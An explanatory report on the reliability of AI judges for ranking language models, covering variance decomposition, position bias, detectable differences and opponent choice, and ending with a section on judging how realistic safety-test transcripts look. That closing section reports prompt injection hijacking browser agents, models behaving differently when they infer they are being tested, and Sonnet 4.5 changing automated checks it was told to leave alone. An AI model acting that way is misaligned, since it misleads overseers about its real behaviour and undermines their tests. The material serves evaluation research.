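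The analysis uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores into parts. One part comes from the systems, because some are better than others across all questions and graders. A second comes from the questions, since all systems score lower on hard ones, and a third from the graders, since some are stricter. Interactions also contribute, such as when a system is unusually good at certain questions or a grader gives a certain system unusually high scores. The rest is more complicated interactions and random variation between runs.

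On MT-Bench, differences between systems made up only 4.5% of the total variation, but much of the other 95.5% doesn't affect the ranking. A strict grader lowers every system's score by the same amount, and so does a hard question. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that these effects matter when a score has to meet a fixed standard, but not when scores are only used to rank systems.

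Interactions between graders and systems affect the systems' ranking. Suppose a grader likes system A's style and gives it 0.2 points more than other graders would. That bias appears on every question, so it stays at 0.2 whether the score is averaged over 30 questions or 3,000. Reducing it requires averaging over other graders with different tastes.

### The reliability limit

Reliability measures how well a ranking would hold up with a new set of questions and graders, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum. The formula is

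reliability = system variance / (system variance + error variance)

where the error variance is

(system-by-question variance / questions) + (system-by-grader variance / graders) + (remaining variance / (questions × graders))

With one grader, adding questions shrinks the first and last terms towards zero but leaves the middle one untouched. Reliability therefore approaches

reliability limit = system variance / (system variance + system-by-grader variance)

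Anand's "ceiling" is a limit on the grader's reliability, not the top of the rating scale. It applies even to a grader whose scores are well below 5.

The published MT-Bench figures show how the limit works. The system variance is 0.044, and the reported limit of 0.60 implies a system-by-grader variance of about 0.029. Putting these and the other variances into the formula gives the following reliabilities:

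| Graders | 30 questions | 300 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Adding a second grader to the 30-question test improves reliability about as much as using ten times as many questions, and it requires only a fifth as many judgments.

Whether a grader's tendency to favor certain systems counts as error depends on the purpose of the test. If a team only wants to know which system GPT-5.4 rates highest, the system-by-grader variance is part of the signal. It becomes error when the team claims that one system is better in general, which is what a benchmark result is usually supposed to show.

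### Better graders and better instructions

The limit for one grader varied a lot with the questions and with the graders in the pool:

| Questions | Nine graders | Six current graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Anand's own set | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The pool of nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. Anand treats the results from the six current graders as the main ones, since nobody would choose the other three today. With those six, one grader can be reliable enough on three of the four sets. MT-Bench falls just short of the 0.8 threshold at 0.798, and reaching it with 30 questions would take five graders.

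The instructions mattered too. With the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight graders, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80 when the graders used MT-Bench's own prompt template, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 at 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The experiment changed all three at once, so it can't show which helped. But like the earlier repairs to absolute scores, it shows that a team can greatly improve its scoring without switching to comparison.

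### The limit under comparison

Anand then had four graders compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. Each grader judged every pair twice in each order, for a total of 4,608 judgments. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems and 19 questions. The reliability limit was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. The graders disagreed so little about the systems that one grader was enough.

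The figure depends heavily on the choice of systems, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini. Graders can easily agree that GPT-5.4-mini is better than a model from 2023. A wider range of systems raises the system variance in the formula, and therefore the limit, even if the graders are no better at telling apart systems of similar quality.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. In a simulation of a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong, a related reliability measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. On a set of short science answers constructed for the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.522 on the same measure and an error-free grader would have scored 0.523, so the score mostly reflected the answers.

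Anand checked for this by leaving out the 2023 models. The limit fell only slightly, to 0.954 when the system came first and 0.974 when the opponent did. The interval for the lower figure was 0.824 to 0.983. Anand argues that the advantage of comparison is larger than the uncertainty, because even 0.824 is above every limit measured for absolute scoring, which ranged from 0.600 to 0.798. But that range excludes the six current graders, whose limits reached 0.93. Comparison clearly beat absolute scoring that used a generic rubric and a mixed pool of graders, but its advantage over absolute scoring with good graders and well-chosen questions is much less certain.

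A fairer test would calculate both limits from the same systems, questions and graders. Most of the absolute scores for this should already exist, because the answers in the comparison test came from the main experiment.

### The advantage of going first

The comparisons also had a large position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers and found a median of 7.0 points, so the order of the answers could matter more than the typical improvement.

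The 8.6 points are the difference between a system's win rates in the two orders, so each order is off by half as much. If a system wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 51.4% when it comes second, its balanced win rate is 55.7%, and always putting it first overstates that by 4.3 points. A comparison between an old and a new system would be off by the full 8.6 points if a developer tested each against a shared opponent and put the new system first but the old one second.

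Putting every system first would solve the problem only if they all got the same bonus. The bonus varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Some of that variation is probably noise, since each system had fewer than 200 judgments per order, but it is too large to ignore.

The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, set out why this works. If q is the grader's real preference for an answer and b is its preference for the first position, then

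verdict when the answer comes first = q + b

verdict when the answer comes second = −q + b

where a positive verdict favours whichever answer comes first. Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, and half their sum is b. Running both orders therefore removes the bias from the average and measures it at the same time.

A team can't skip this step by correcting for a known bias, because the direction of the bias varies by model. On a scale from −2 to 2, Gondara and colleagues measured a bias of 0.89 towards the first answer for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and 0.33 towards the second for models from DeepSeek and Qwen. When asked to compare an answer with itself, the Nemotron model called a tie only 42% of the time. With four answers in a fixed order, it gave first place to the first one listed 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

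Position bias also depends on the task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose the second. But in *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the first answer's win rate under the same model was only 4.1 points from 50%. Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt can reverse the bias. When the news article came before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary shown first in both orders for 52% of pairs. When the article came after them, the model was more likely to favour the second. In most cases, the judges favoured the summary next to the article.

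Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Two of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, but were also the most biased by position, with first-answer win rates 19 and 12.5 points away from 50%. Stronger judges tend to be less biased, but they still have some bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest model tested and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate ones.

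Running both orders requires extra judgments, and some pairs still yield no information about quality. When a judge picks the answer shown first both times, the two verdicts cancel out and the pair counts as a tie. Letting judges call a tie themselves doesn't reliably help. Under the simplest prompt used by Zarei and colleagues, it made verdicts less consistent between orders in six of eight set-ups, partly because judges called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Combining the tie option with reflection helped, but judges then called so many ties that they named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases.

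Absolute scoring also has a position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which a rubric listed its five possible scores. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time on average, but Gemma-3-27B chose the last one about 30% of the time on two of the four datasets. Changing the order changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Averaging over three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from averaging over ten.

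### The smallest detectable difference

A reliability of 0.986 doesn't mean that a test can separate two similar systems. For that, the more useful figure is the smallest detectable difference:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

Anand estimates that when one grader compares answers to 30 questions in both orders, the win rates of two equally good systems will differ by more than 19.1 percentage points only about 5% of the time. If one system beats GPT-4o-mini 50% of the time and another beats it 65% of the time, the second may well be no better. To exceed that margin, the second would need to win more than 69% of the time, which would put it about 140 Elo points ahead.

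A system that really is 19.1 points better will show a significant lead only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the lead as to enlarge it. Detecting a real difference 80% of the time, the standard used in the earlier examples, requires a gap of about 27 points.

Adding questions lowers the smallest detectable difference, to 10.1 points with Arena-Hard's 500 questions and 9.8 with AlpacaEval 2's 805. But according to the formula, no number of questions would bring it below about 9 points with one grader, which is still more than the median published improvement of 7.0. Of the 53 published improvements, 37 were too small to detect with one grader at the benchmarks' usual sizes, and 27 were too small even with two.

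This is compatible with the high reliability because the systems differed so much. Their win rates had a standard deviation of about 28 points, while a grader's taste for particular systems typically moved a win rate by about 3 points. A 3-point bias hardly changes a ranking of systems spread this widely, but it can easily reverse the order of two systems 2 points apart.

Absolute scores had the same problem. With one of nine possible graders and 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale. The median published improvement across 60 papers was 0.28 points. The closest match is MT-Bench, where all 17 published improvements were smaller than the 0.54 points detectable with its full 80 questions. These thresholds come from Anand's graders and rubric, so they are only a rough guide to the differences detectable in each paper.

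### Win rates can saturate too

As mentioned earlier, a fixed opponent that is far too weak or too strong barely separates the systems, much like a saturated rating scale.

In an invented example, system A is 100 Elo points better than system B. The table shows their expected win rates against three opponents and how many comparisons each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

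| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | Gap | Comparisons per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between A and B | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14.3 points | about 190 |
| 400 points weaker than that | 93.0% | 88.2% | 4.8 points | about 580 |
| 800 points weaker than that | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points | about 4,900 |

An opponent that is far too strong has the same effect in reverse. In principle, Elo ratings correct for this by stretching the gaps near 0% and 100%, so all three rows would give a lead of 100 points. But stretching also magnifies noise, which is why the number of comparisons rises so steeply.

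In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of a fixed opponent affects model rankings, using 22 models, 750 Arena-Hard prompts and five AI judges. They used each model in turn as the opponent and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a rank correlation of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model, at 0.818. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compared with each other.

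The correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes also varied with the choice of opponent, from 0.32 to 0.58. A bad opponent lowered it about as much as a bad judge did.

Even with a good opponent, many comparisons don't help rank two systems, because a prompt can't separate them if both beat the opponent on it. With DeepSeek-V3 judging, two systems got different verdicts in 61% of cases against o3 Mini, the opponent that separated systems most often, and in 45% against o3. Detecting that one system does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them would take about 1,000 prompts with o3 Mini as the opponent and 1,400 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750.

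Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a mid-ranked opponent and testing it on a few prompts to check that it separates the systems. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst opponents. The researchers also suggest avoiding a shared opponent where possible. A team that has improved an existing system can compare the new version directly with the old one, and a team with only three systems can compare all the pairs with the same number of judgments as a shared opponent would require.

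In Anand's test, win rates against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 10% to 87%, so it was a reasonable opponent for the models tested. It would be a poor choice for comparing the leading models of late 2026, which should beat a small model from 2024 nearly every time.

### Graders can agree and be wrong

The reliability formula counts disagreement between graders as error, so it doesn't count a bias that every grader shares. If all graders prefer long answers, wordy systems get higher scores, which increases the variance between systems and makes the test look more reliable. Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variation between systems on the public benchmarks.

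Anand also compared reliability with accuracy on a set of news summaries that three experts had rated. Going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. The graders' top three systems matched the experts' top three 23% to 32% of the time, not much better than the 19% expected by chance. Extra graders and articles didn't improve this.

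The AI graders agreed with one another about these systems more than the experts did. The published variances imply a reliability limit of about 0.75 for a single expert and 0.88 to 0.93 for a single AI grader. This could mean AI models grade more carefully, or that they have similar tastes because companies train them in similar ways.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides evidence for shared mistakes. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

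effective votes = graders / (1 + (graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But comparison didn't make the models' errors more independent, since they were worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where they chose between two answers.

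Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models and decision models, another kind of AI grader, tended to make the same mistakes.

A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of conversations, one of which contains a single planted flaw, such as an invented fact or a forgotten instruction. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. A judge that prefers the longer conversation would pick the better one about half the time by luck, but it would rarely also find the turn and name the flaw.

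For ordinary evaluations, a small sample of human verdicts can reveal and correct a judge's errors. For example, a judge might recognize 90% of a system's real wins but also count 30% of its losses as wins. If the system really wins half its comparisons, the judge will report a win rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. With those two rates estimated from the human verdicts, we can work back from 60% to the true figure of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied this kind of correction to Chatbot Arena data, with human votes on 10% of the pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's uncorrected verdicts could put models in the wrong order, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the human one. The correction can't remove a bias that the human voters share.

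## Checking Elo rankings against known right answers

Questions with known right answers allow a stricter check on a ranking than human votes do. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had AI graders compare models' answers to such questions without an answer key, then tested whether the resulting ranking matched the models' accuracy.

### Five benchmarks without the answer key

The questions came from five established benchmarks. The researchers removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers, whose style could then sway the grader. The grader saw two answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was correct. It could not call a tie. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices to produce a ranking. As a baseline, the same grader marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not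 attempted.

The table shows the share of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order when the grader was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The first four figures for direct marking are converted from the paper's rounded correlations.

| Benchmark | Subject | Models | Comparison | Direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 12 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 10 | 8.9% | 6.7% |
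| GSM8K | School mathematics | 27 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 13 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 11 | 20.0% | 38.2% |

On the first four benchmarks, the comparison ranking had a rank correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, so the grader recovered nearly the right order without being told which answers were right. Direct marking did slightly better on all four and took one judgment per answer, while comparison took about two to five.

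The two methods performed about equally well on average across the five benchmarks, so the evidence for preferring comparison comes from graders that don't know the subject. The Kendall correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for comparison and 0.76 for direct marking with gpt-oss-20b, 0.82 and 0.83 with the larger gpt-oss-120b, and 0.81 and 0.85 with OpenAI's o3.

### When the grader doesn't know the answers

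When gpt-oss-20b takes SimpleQA itself, it gets only 4.9% of the questions right, so it can rarely check an answer from its own knowledge. Its comparisons still misordered only 11 of the 55 pairs of models, against 21 for its direct marks. (A table in the paper's appendix implies 12 instead of 11.) Results for the other graders varied widely:

| Grader | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | Pairs misordered, comparison | Pairs misordered, direct marking |
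|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Pairwise comparison did better than absolute scoring with three of the four weak graders, though only slightly with gpt-oss-120b. It didn't make a weak grader reliable, because Phi-4's comparisons misplaced 42% of pairs when a random order would misplace about 50%.

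The SimpleQA test also somewhat favoured comparison. Claude models declined to answer 36% to 62% of the questions, and the reference ranking counted only the questions each model attempted. The researchers removed pairs containing a non-answer from the comparisons, but a direct marker had to recognise non-answers itself. Phi-4 marked 77% of them as incorrect, which unfairly lowered the cautious models' scores. Its results on MMLU-Pro are better evidence for comparison, because the researchers didn't filter out such pairs there. On that test, the Kendall correlation with accuracy was −0.09 for Phi-4's direct marks and 0.91 for its comparisons.

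Unlike the other weak graders, Gemma put most of the models in the right order. It marked poorly, passing 91.3% of the answers that models attempted, but it failed 7.6% to 21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2% to 2.2% from the three most accurate. Over 500 questions, that difference was enough to produce a mostly correct ranking.

A poor grader can still rank models correctly. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A model with 50% accuracy then gets a pass rate of 75%, and a model with 40% accuracy gets 72%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3, but the more accurate model still ranks higher. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that, with enough questions, right-or-wrong marks rank models correctly if the grader does better than chance and has the same error rates for every model.

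The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ. If the grader passes 70% of the second model's wrong answers, perhaps because they sound more convincing, that model's pass rate rises to 78% and it ranks above the better model.

Weak graders are especially prone to uneven errors when they judge stronger models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case. For example, a grader gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and 40 wrong, and marks every model against its own answers. Model A gets the same 60 right plus 20 more, and model B gets the same 60 plus 10 more. On the other 40 questions, the grader counts right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. It therefore gives A a score of 80 and B a score of 90, although A is better.

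### Pass or fail is not a graded scale

The baseline in these tests was a right-or-wrong mark. It can't saturate the way a 1–5 scale does when good and excellent answers both get a 5, because a factual answer can't be better than correct. Remeli and Hardt's results are therefore weak evidence on whether pairwise comparison recovers differences that a saturated scale has lost.

Graded scales also lack the guarantee that Vossler and colleagues prove for right-or-wrong marks. With three or more levels, even a perfectly consistent grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader scores from 1 to 3 and scores 1s and 3s correctly, but gives a 1 to 90% of the answers that deserve a 2. A model whose answers all deserve a 2 averages 1.1. A model with 70% 1s and 30% 3s averages 1.6 and ranks first, although the first model's true average is higher, at 2.0.

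*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested a graded scale against a known reward in a simulated landing task. Both AI judges matched the reward more often when they compared descriptions of the task in pairs than when they scored each one. The stronger judge bunched its scores at the extremes, with 731 descriptions at 9 and 274 at 0, so half of the pairs tied. When it compared descriptions directly, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

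Absolute scoring did better than pairwise comparison in Gera, Boni and colleagues' *JuStRank* (2024), which ranked 63 systems on 500 prompts and checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena's human votes. Most of the ten language models tested as judges ranked the systems more accurately when they scored answers from 0 to 100, or with five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", than when they compared answers with those of a fixed opponent. GPT-4o was the notable exception. The opponent was an early version of GPT-4, and comparison might have done better with a better-matched opponent. But the result also shows that averaging over many prompts can make up for ties on individual answers.

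### Why style did little harm

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. Yet the ranking barely changed when they added Chatbot Arena's style-control terms and a term for the grader's preference for its own company's models.

Graders' style preferences could have badly distorted the ranking. Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 28% of questions, only B is right on 18%, and both are right or both wrong on the other 54%. A grader that picks the right answer 90% of the time when only one model is right, and otherwise chooses at random, prefers A in 54% of comparisons. If the grader instead likes B's style enough to choose it in more than about 57% of the pairs where both are right or both wrong, B ranks above A despite being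 10 percentage points less accurate.

That didn't happen because the grader's preferences in evenly matched pairs mostly favoured the more accurate model. A ranking that Remeli and Hardt built from those pairs alone misordered only 16% of model pairs on average. As expected, pairs with exactly one right answer were more informative, and using only those cut the share of misordered model pairs from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

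An earlier study, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), found that AI judges of mathematics were similarly biased towards models that performed better on the task, possibly because those models wrote more convincingly. This bias produces wrong verdicts when the weaker model has the right answer, but it pushes the overall ranking towards the correct order.

### The repetition experiment

Repetition was one feature that influenced the grader. Some models keep going after their final answer, repeating a phrase over and over or writing new questions in the same format and answering those too. Remeli and Hardt call this echo.

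They first used gpt-oss-120b to look for echo in the BIG-Bench Hard answers and found it in 65% of them. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model. Answers with echo were less likely to be correct and less likely to win, but this didn't show that echo made them lose, because the grader might have detected that they came from weaker models.

The researchers took 500 pairs in which neither answer had echo and both were right or both were wrong. They made two altered versions of each pair, one with three repeats of the question and answer added to the end of answer A, and one with them added to the end of answer B. The content of the answers stayed the same. The grader, now o3, judged the original pair and both altered versions.

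| Version | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Repeats added to A | 29% |
| Original answers | 65% |
| Repeats added to B | 81% |

Adding repeats to A lowered its win rate by 36 percentage points, or about 263 Elo points. Nothing else had changed, so the repetition must have caused the drop. A's original 65% win rate may reflect a position bias, but that wouldn't explain the differences between versions.

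The researchers repeated the test on 108 pairs in which only one answer was right. Moving the repeats from B to A lowered A's win rate by 7 points, compared with 52 in the first test. The 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 21 points to a rise of 6, so the effect may be zero. Remeli and Hardt say the effect disappears, but 108 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Repetition therefore decided close calls but had much less influence when one answer was clearly better. o3 could often identify the right answer. Repetition may have more influence on a weak grader that can't, because such a grader may treat every pair as a close call.

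Repetition is irrelevant when the only criterion is correctness, but it helped the ranking here because the less accurate models happened to repeat themselves more. It would not help rank models that all stop properly, as GPT-4o did.

### Biased verdicts and biased rankings

Tripathi and colleagues flipped about 35% of comparison verdicts by rewriting the losing answer in a different style. A ranking can still be accurate even if single verdicts are this easy to flip, because it averages over thousands of them. The errors largely cancel out if a bias helps and hurts each model about equally often.

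Errors in comparing closely matched items also harm a ranking less than errors in comparing items far apart in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* simulated graders that all agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time but erred on different pairs. The rankings were much less accurate when the errors fell on pairs that should have been easy to judge.

Tests with real graders showed the same pattern. When judging which school texts were easier to understand, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma's inconsistent verdicts were mostly on close pairs, and its verdicts on the others were enough to recover much of the teachers' ranking.

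Averaging can't remove a bias that consistently favours one model. Gera and colleagues add that even a judge that is usually right can rank models badly if its errors are concentrated on one of them.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how large this problem can be for open-ended questions. Five AI judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena match-ups that humans had also voted on. The Kendall correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

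More verdicts didn't fix the weaker results. On 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear favourite, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably identified it in 22, with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. It consistently favoured Anthropic's systems more than the voters did. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its results, and the voters' favourite wasn't necessarily the better system. Still, a team without human votes or right answers wouldn't know whether its judge was more like Haiku or Luna.

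### Limits of the accuracy test

Remeli and Hardt's results apply to questions with definite answers. The models also differed widely in ability, which makes ranking easier. On SimpleQA, the three most accurate models got 44.6% to 53.8% of attempted questions right, and the three least accurate got 4.4% to 10.9%.

The researchers also removed models until the rest were all at least one percentage point apart in accuracy. This seems to have made little difference, because when they restored the closely matched models for GSM8K, increasing the number of models from 27 to 41, the Kendall correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

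A more serious limit is that none of the tested models was trained specifically to win comparisons. A developer could train a weak model to stop repeating itself, and it would win more close comparisons without becoming more accurate. If enough developers did this, repetition would no longer be a sign of low accuracy.

Like any Elo ranking, the comparison ranking can't show that every model is bad. Direct marking by a weak grader might not show it either, since Gemma gave failing marks to at most 21.6% of the answers from each of the three least accurate models on SimpleQA.

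To learn how accurate the models are, an evaluator needs right answers to at least some of the questions. A grader's marks can reduce the number needed, but Dorner and colleagues prove that they reduce it by at most half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it is marking.

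## Judging whether a safety test looks real: when the two methods disagree

Remeli and Hardt could check their graders against right answers. Researchers can do the same when graders judge whether a transcript came from a safety test or from real use, because they know each transcript's source. A safety test is weaker evidence of an AI model's normal behaviour if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. The model might behave well only because it infers that someone is probably checking, or badly because it infers that nothing in the test has real consequences.

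*WARP* tested whether malicious instructions could take control of AI agents that use web browsers when hidden in material the agents work with. On one benchmark, adding an explicit cue that this was an evaluation lowered the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated cue of the same length didn't lower it.

Researchers therefore want to know how realistic their tests look, and they usually ask an AI judge. In one study, the same judges used both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, and the two methods gave very different answers.

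### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied tests made with Anthropic's auditing tool Petri. In a Petri test, one AI model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions, such as the contents of a file it opens. An AI judge then reads the test transcript next to a transcript from real use and ranks the two by realism. The judge repeats this with 25 or 30 real transcripts, and

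realism win rate = pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for the real transcript / all pairs

A judge that always spots the test gives a win rate of 0%, and one that can't tell the difference gives about 50%.

The researchers preferred this measure to two earlier ones. The first counts how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, so it misses any suspicion that the model doesn't mention. In the second, a judge rates one transcript at a time from 0 (a test) to 10 (real), so the scores depend on how well calibrated the judge is. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated real transcripts this way, it confidently labelled some of them as tests.

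In the main experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without changing the project's automated checks, one of which was impossible to pass. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the tests' realism, and the average win rate was 4.6% for the standard tests and 32.8% for a revised set. The revised tests also scored as more realistic on both earlier measures. Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule against changing the checks at similar rates in both sets, so making a test more realistic doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

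Kissane and colleagues also liked that the win rate varied smoothly between transcripts, while the 0–10 ratings clustered around a few values. This is the familiar argument that comparison reveals differences between items that would get the same score. But each win rate averages at least 25 verdicts, so it would look smoother than a single rating even if the judge were no better at comparing transcripts than at rating them.

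### The same judges, asked both ways

Menon's LessWrong post *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* (2026) used ten Petri transcripts and ten real ones. In five of the Petri transcripts, the tested model learned that it would be shut down, and in the other five it discovered that its actions were being monitored. The real transcripts were technical conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with an AI model.

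Two judges, Sonnet 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.5, rated each transcript on its own three times, from 0 (synthetic) to 10 (real). They also compared every test with every real conversation, three times in each order, for 300 comparisons per scenario. Menon slightly changed the comparison prompt so that the judges considered whether a transcript was real or synthetic under both methods.

To make the two methods comparable, Menon averaged each transcript's ratings and counted how often a test scored higher than a real conversation, which never happened. The ranges in the table cover the two scenarios.

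| Judge | Win rate implied by separate ratings | Win rate in comparisons, both orders | Difference between the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 28% to 45% | 30 to 43 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 0% | 4.4% to 7% | 7 to 9 points |

Sonnet scored every test below every real conversation when it read them separately. In pairwise comparison, its 45% puts the tests just 35 Elo points behind the real conversations. A team that saw only the pairwise result would conclude that its tests were almost indistinguishable from real use.

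Both judges found a test more realistic when it came second, and their written reasons changed with the order too. Sonnet described one transcript as "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and as "a genuine research implementation" when it came second. Opus's reasons changed in this way less often. A judge's reasons are therefore an uncertain guide to what gives a test away, because they may justify a verdict that the order influenced.

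Sonnet also preferred the second transcript when judging tests made with Kissane and colleagues' revised method. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, none of those tests fooled Opus, even when they came second.

### Why balancing the order didn't fix it

Judging each pair in both orders works well for ranking systems, because a pair counts as a tie when the judge picks the second answer both times. In a realism test, however, that tie counts as half a success at fooling the judge.

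Suppose a judge correctly identifies the test in 60% of pairs and, in the other 40%, calls the second transcript real regardless of its content. The tests win 0% of the time when they come first and 40% of the time when they come second. Averaged over both orders, their win rate is 20%, even though none of those wins reflects how realistic the tests are.

The balanced win rate equals the win rate in the less favourable position plus half the difference between the two positions. Half the difference is 3.5 to 4.5 points for Opus, which is at least half of its balanced win rate in both scenarios. For Sonnet, it is 15 to 21.5 points. Even when the tests came first, Sonnet must have mistaken them for real at least 6% of the time, so position bias doesn't explain all of its errors.

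Other kinds of noise also push the result towards 50%. A judge that chose at random would give even the crudest fake a win rate of about 50%, the same as a perfect imitation. In an ordinary ranking, noise makes it harder to show that one system is better than another, but here it makes the tests look more realistic than they are.

Menon averaged three separate ratings for each transcript, while each comparison was a single verdict, which gave the ratings one advantage. Thurstone's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If all the noise varied randomly between readings, averaging three readings would reduce a 7% win rate to about 0.5%. With only 50 pairs of transcripts per scenario, that would usually mean no wins, so averaging could explain the whole disagreement for Opus.

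It can't explain Sonnet's, because the same calculation only reduces 28% to about 16%, or eight of the 50 pairs, and 45% to about 41%. Sonnet does seem to have judged these transcripts worse in pairs.

Menon suggests that judges become less certain when a second transcript is present, but doesn't establish why. Length may contribute, since the judge had to read another conversation in addition to a test transcript of up to 75,000 characters. Jeong and colleagues' judges did better on deceptive answers when they analysed each answer separately before comparing them.

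This is nearly the reverse of GPT-5's result with chatbot answers, where comparison recovered differences that tied scores had hidden. Here, the separate ratings already distinguished every test from every real conversation, so comparison could only add errors.

### How far to trust the separate ratings

The judge perfectly separated ten tests from ten real conversations, but this doesn't show that it can recognise tests in general. The tests were simulated coding sessions in which the model used tools, while the real transcripts were ordinary chats, so the judge could have separated them by format alone. The 0% might not hold up against real coding sessions. The difference in format doesn't explain why the pairwise comparisons did worse, though, because the judge could see it there too.

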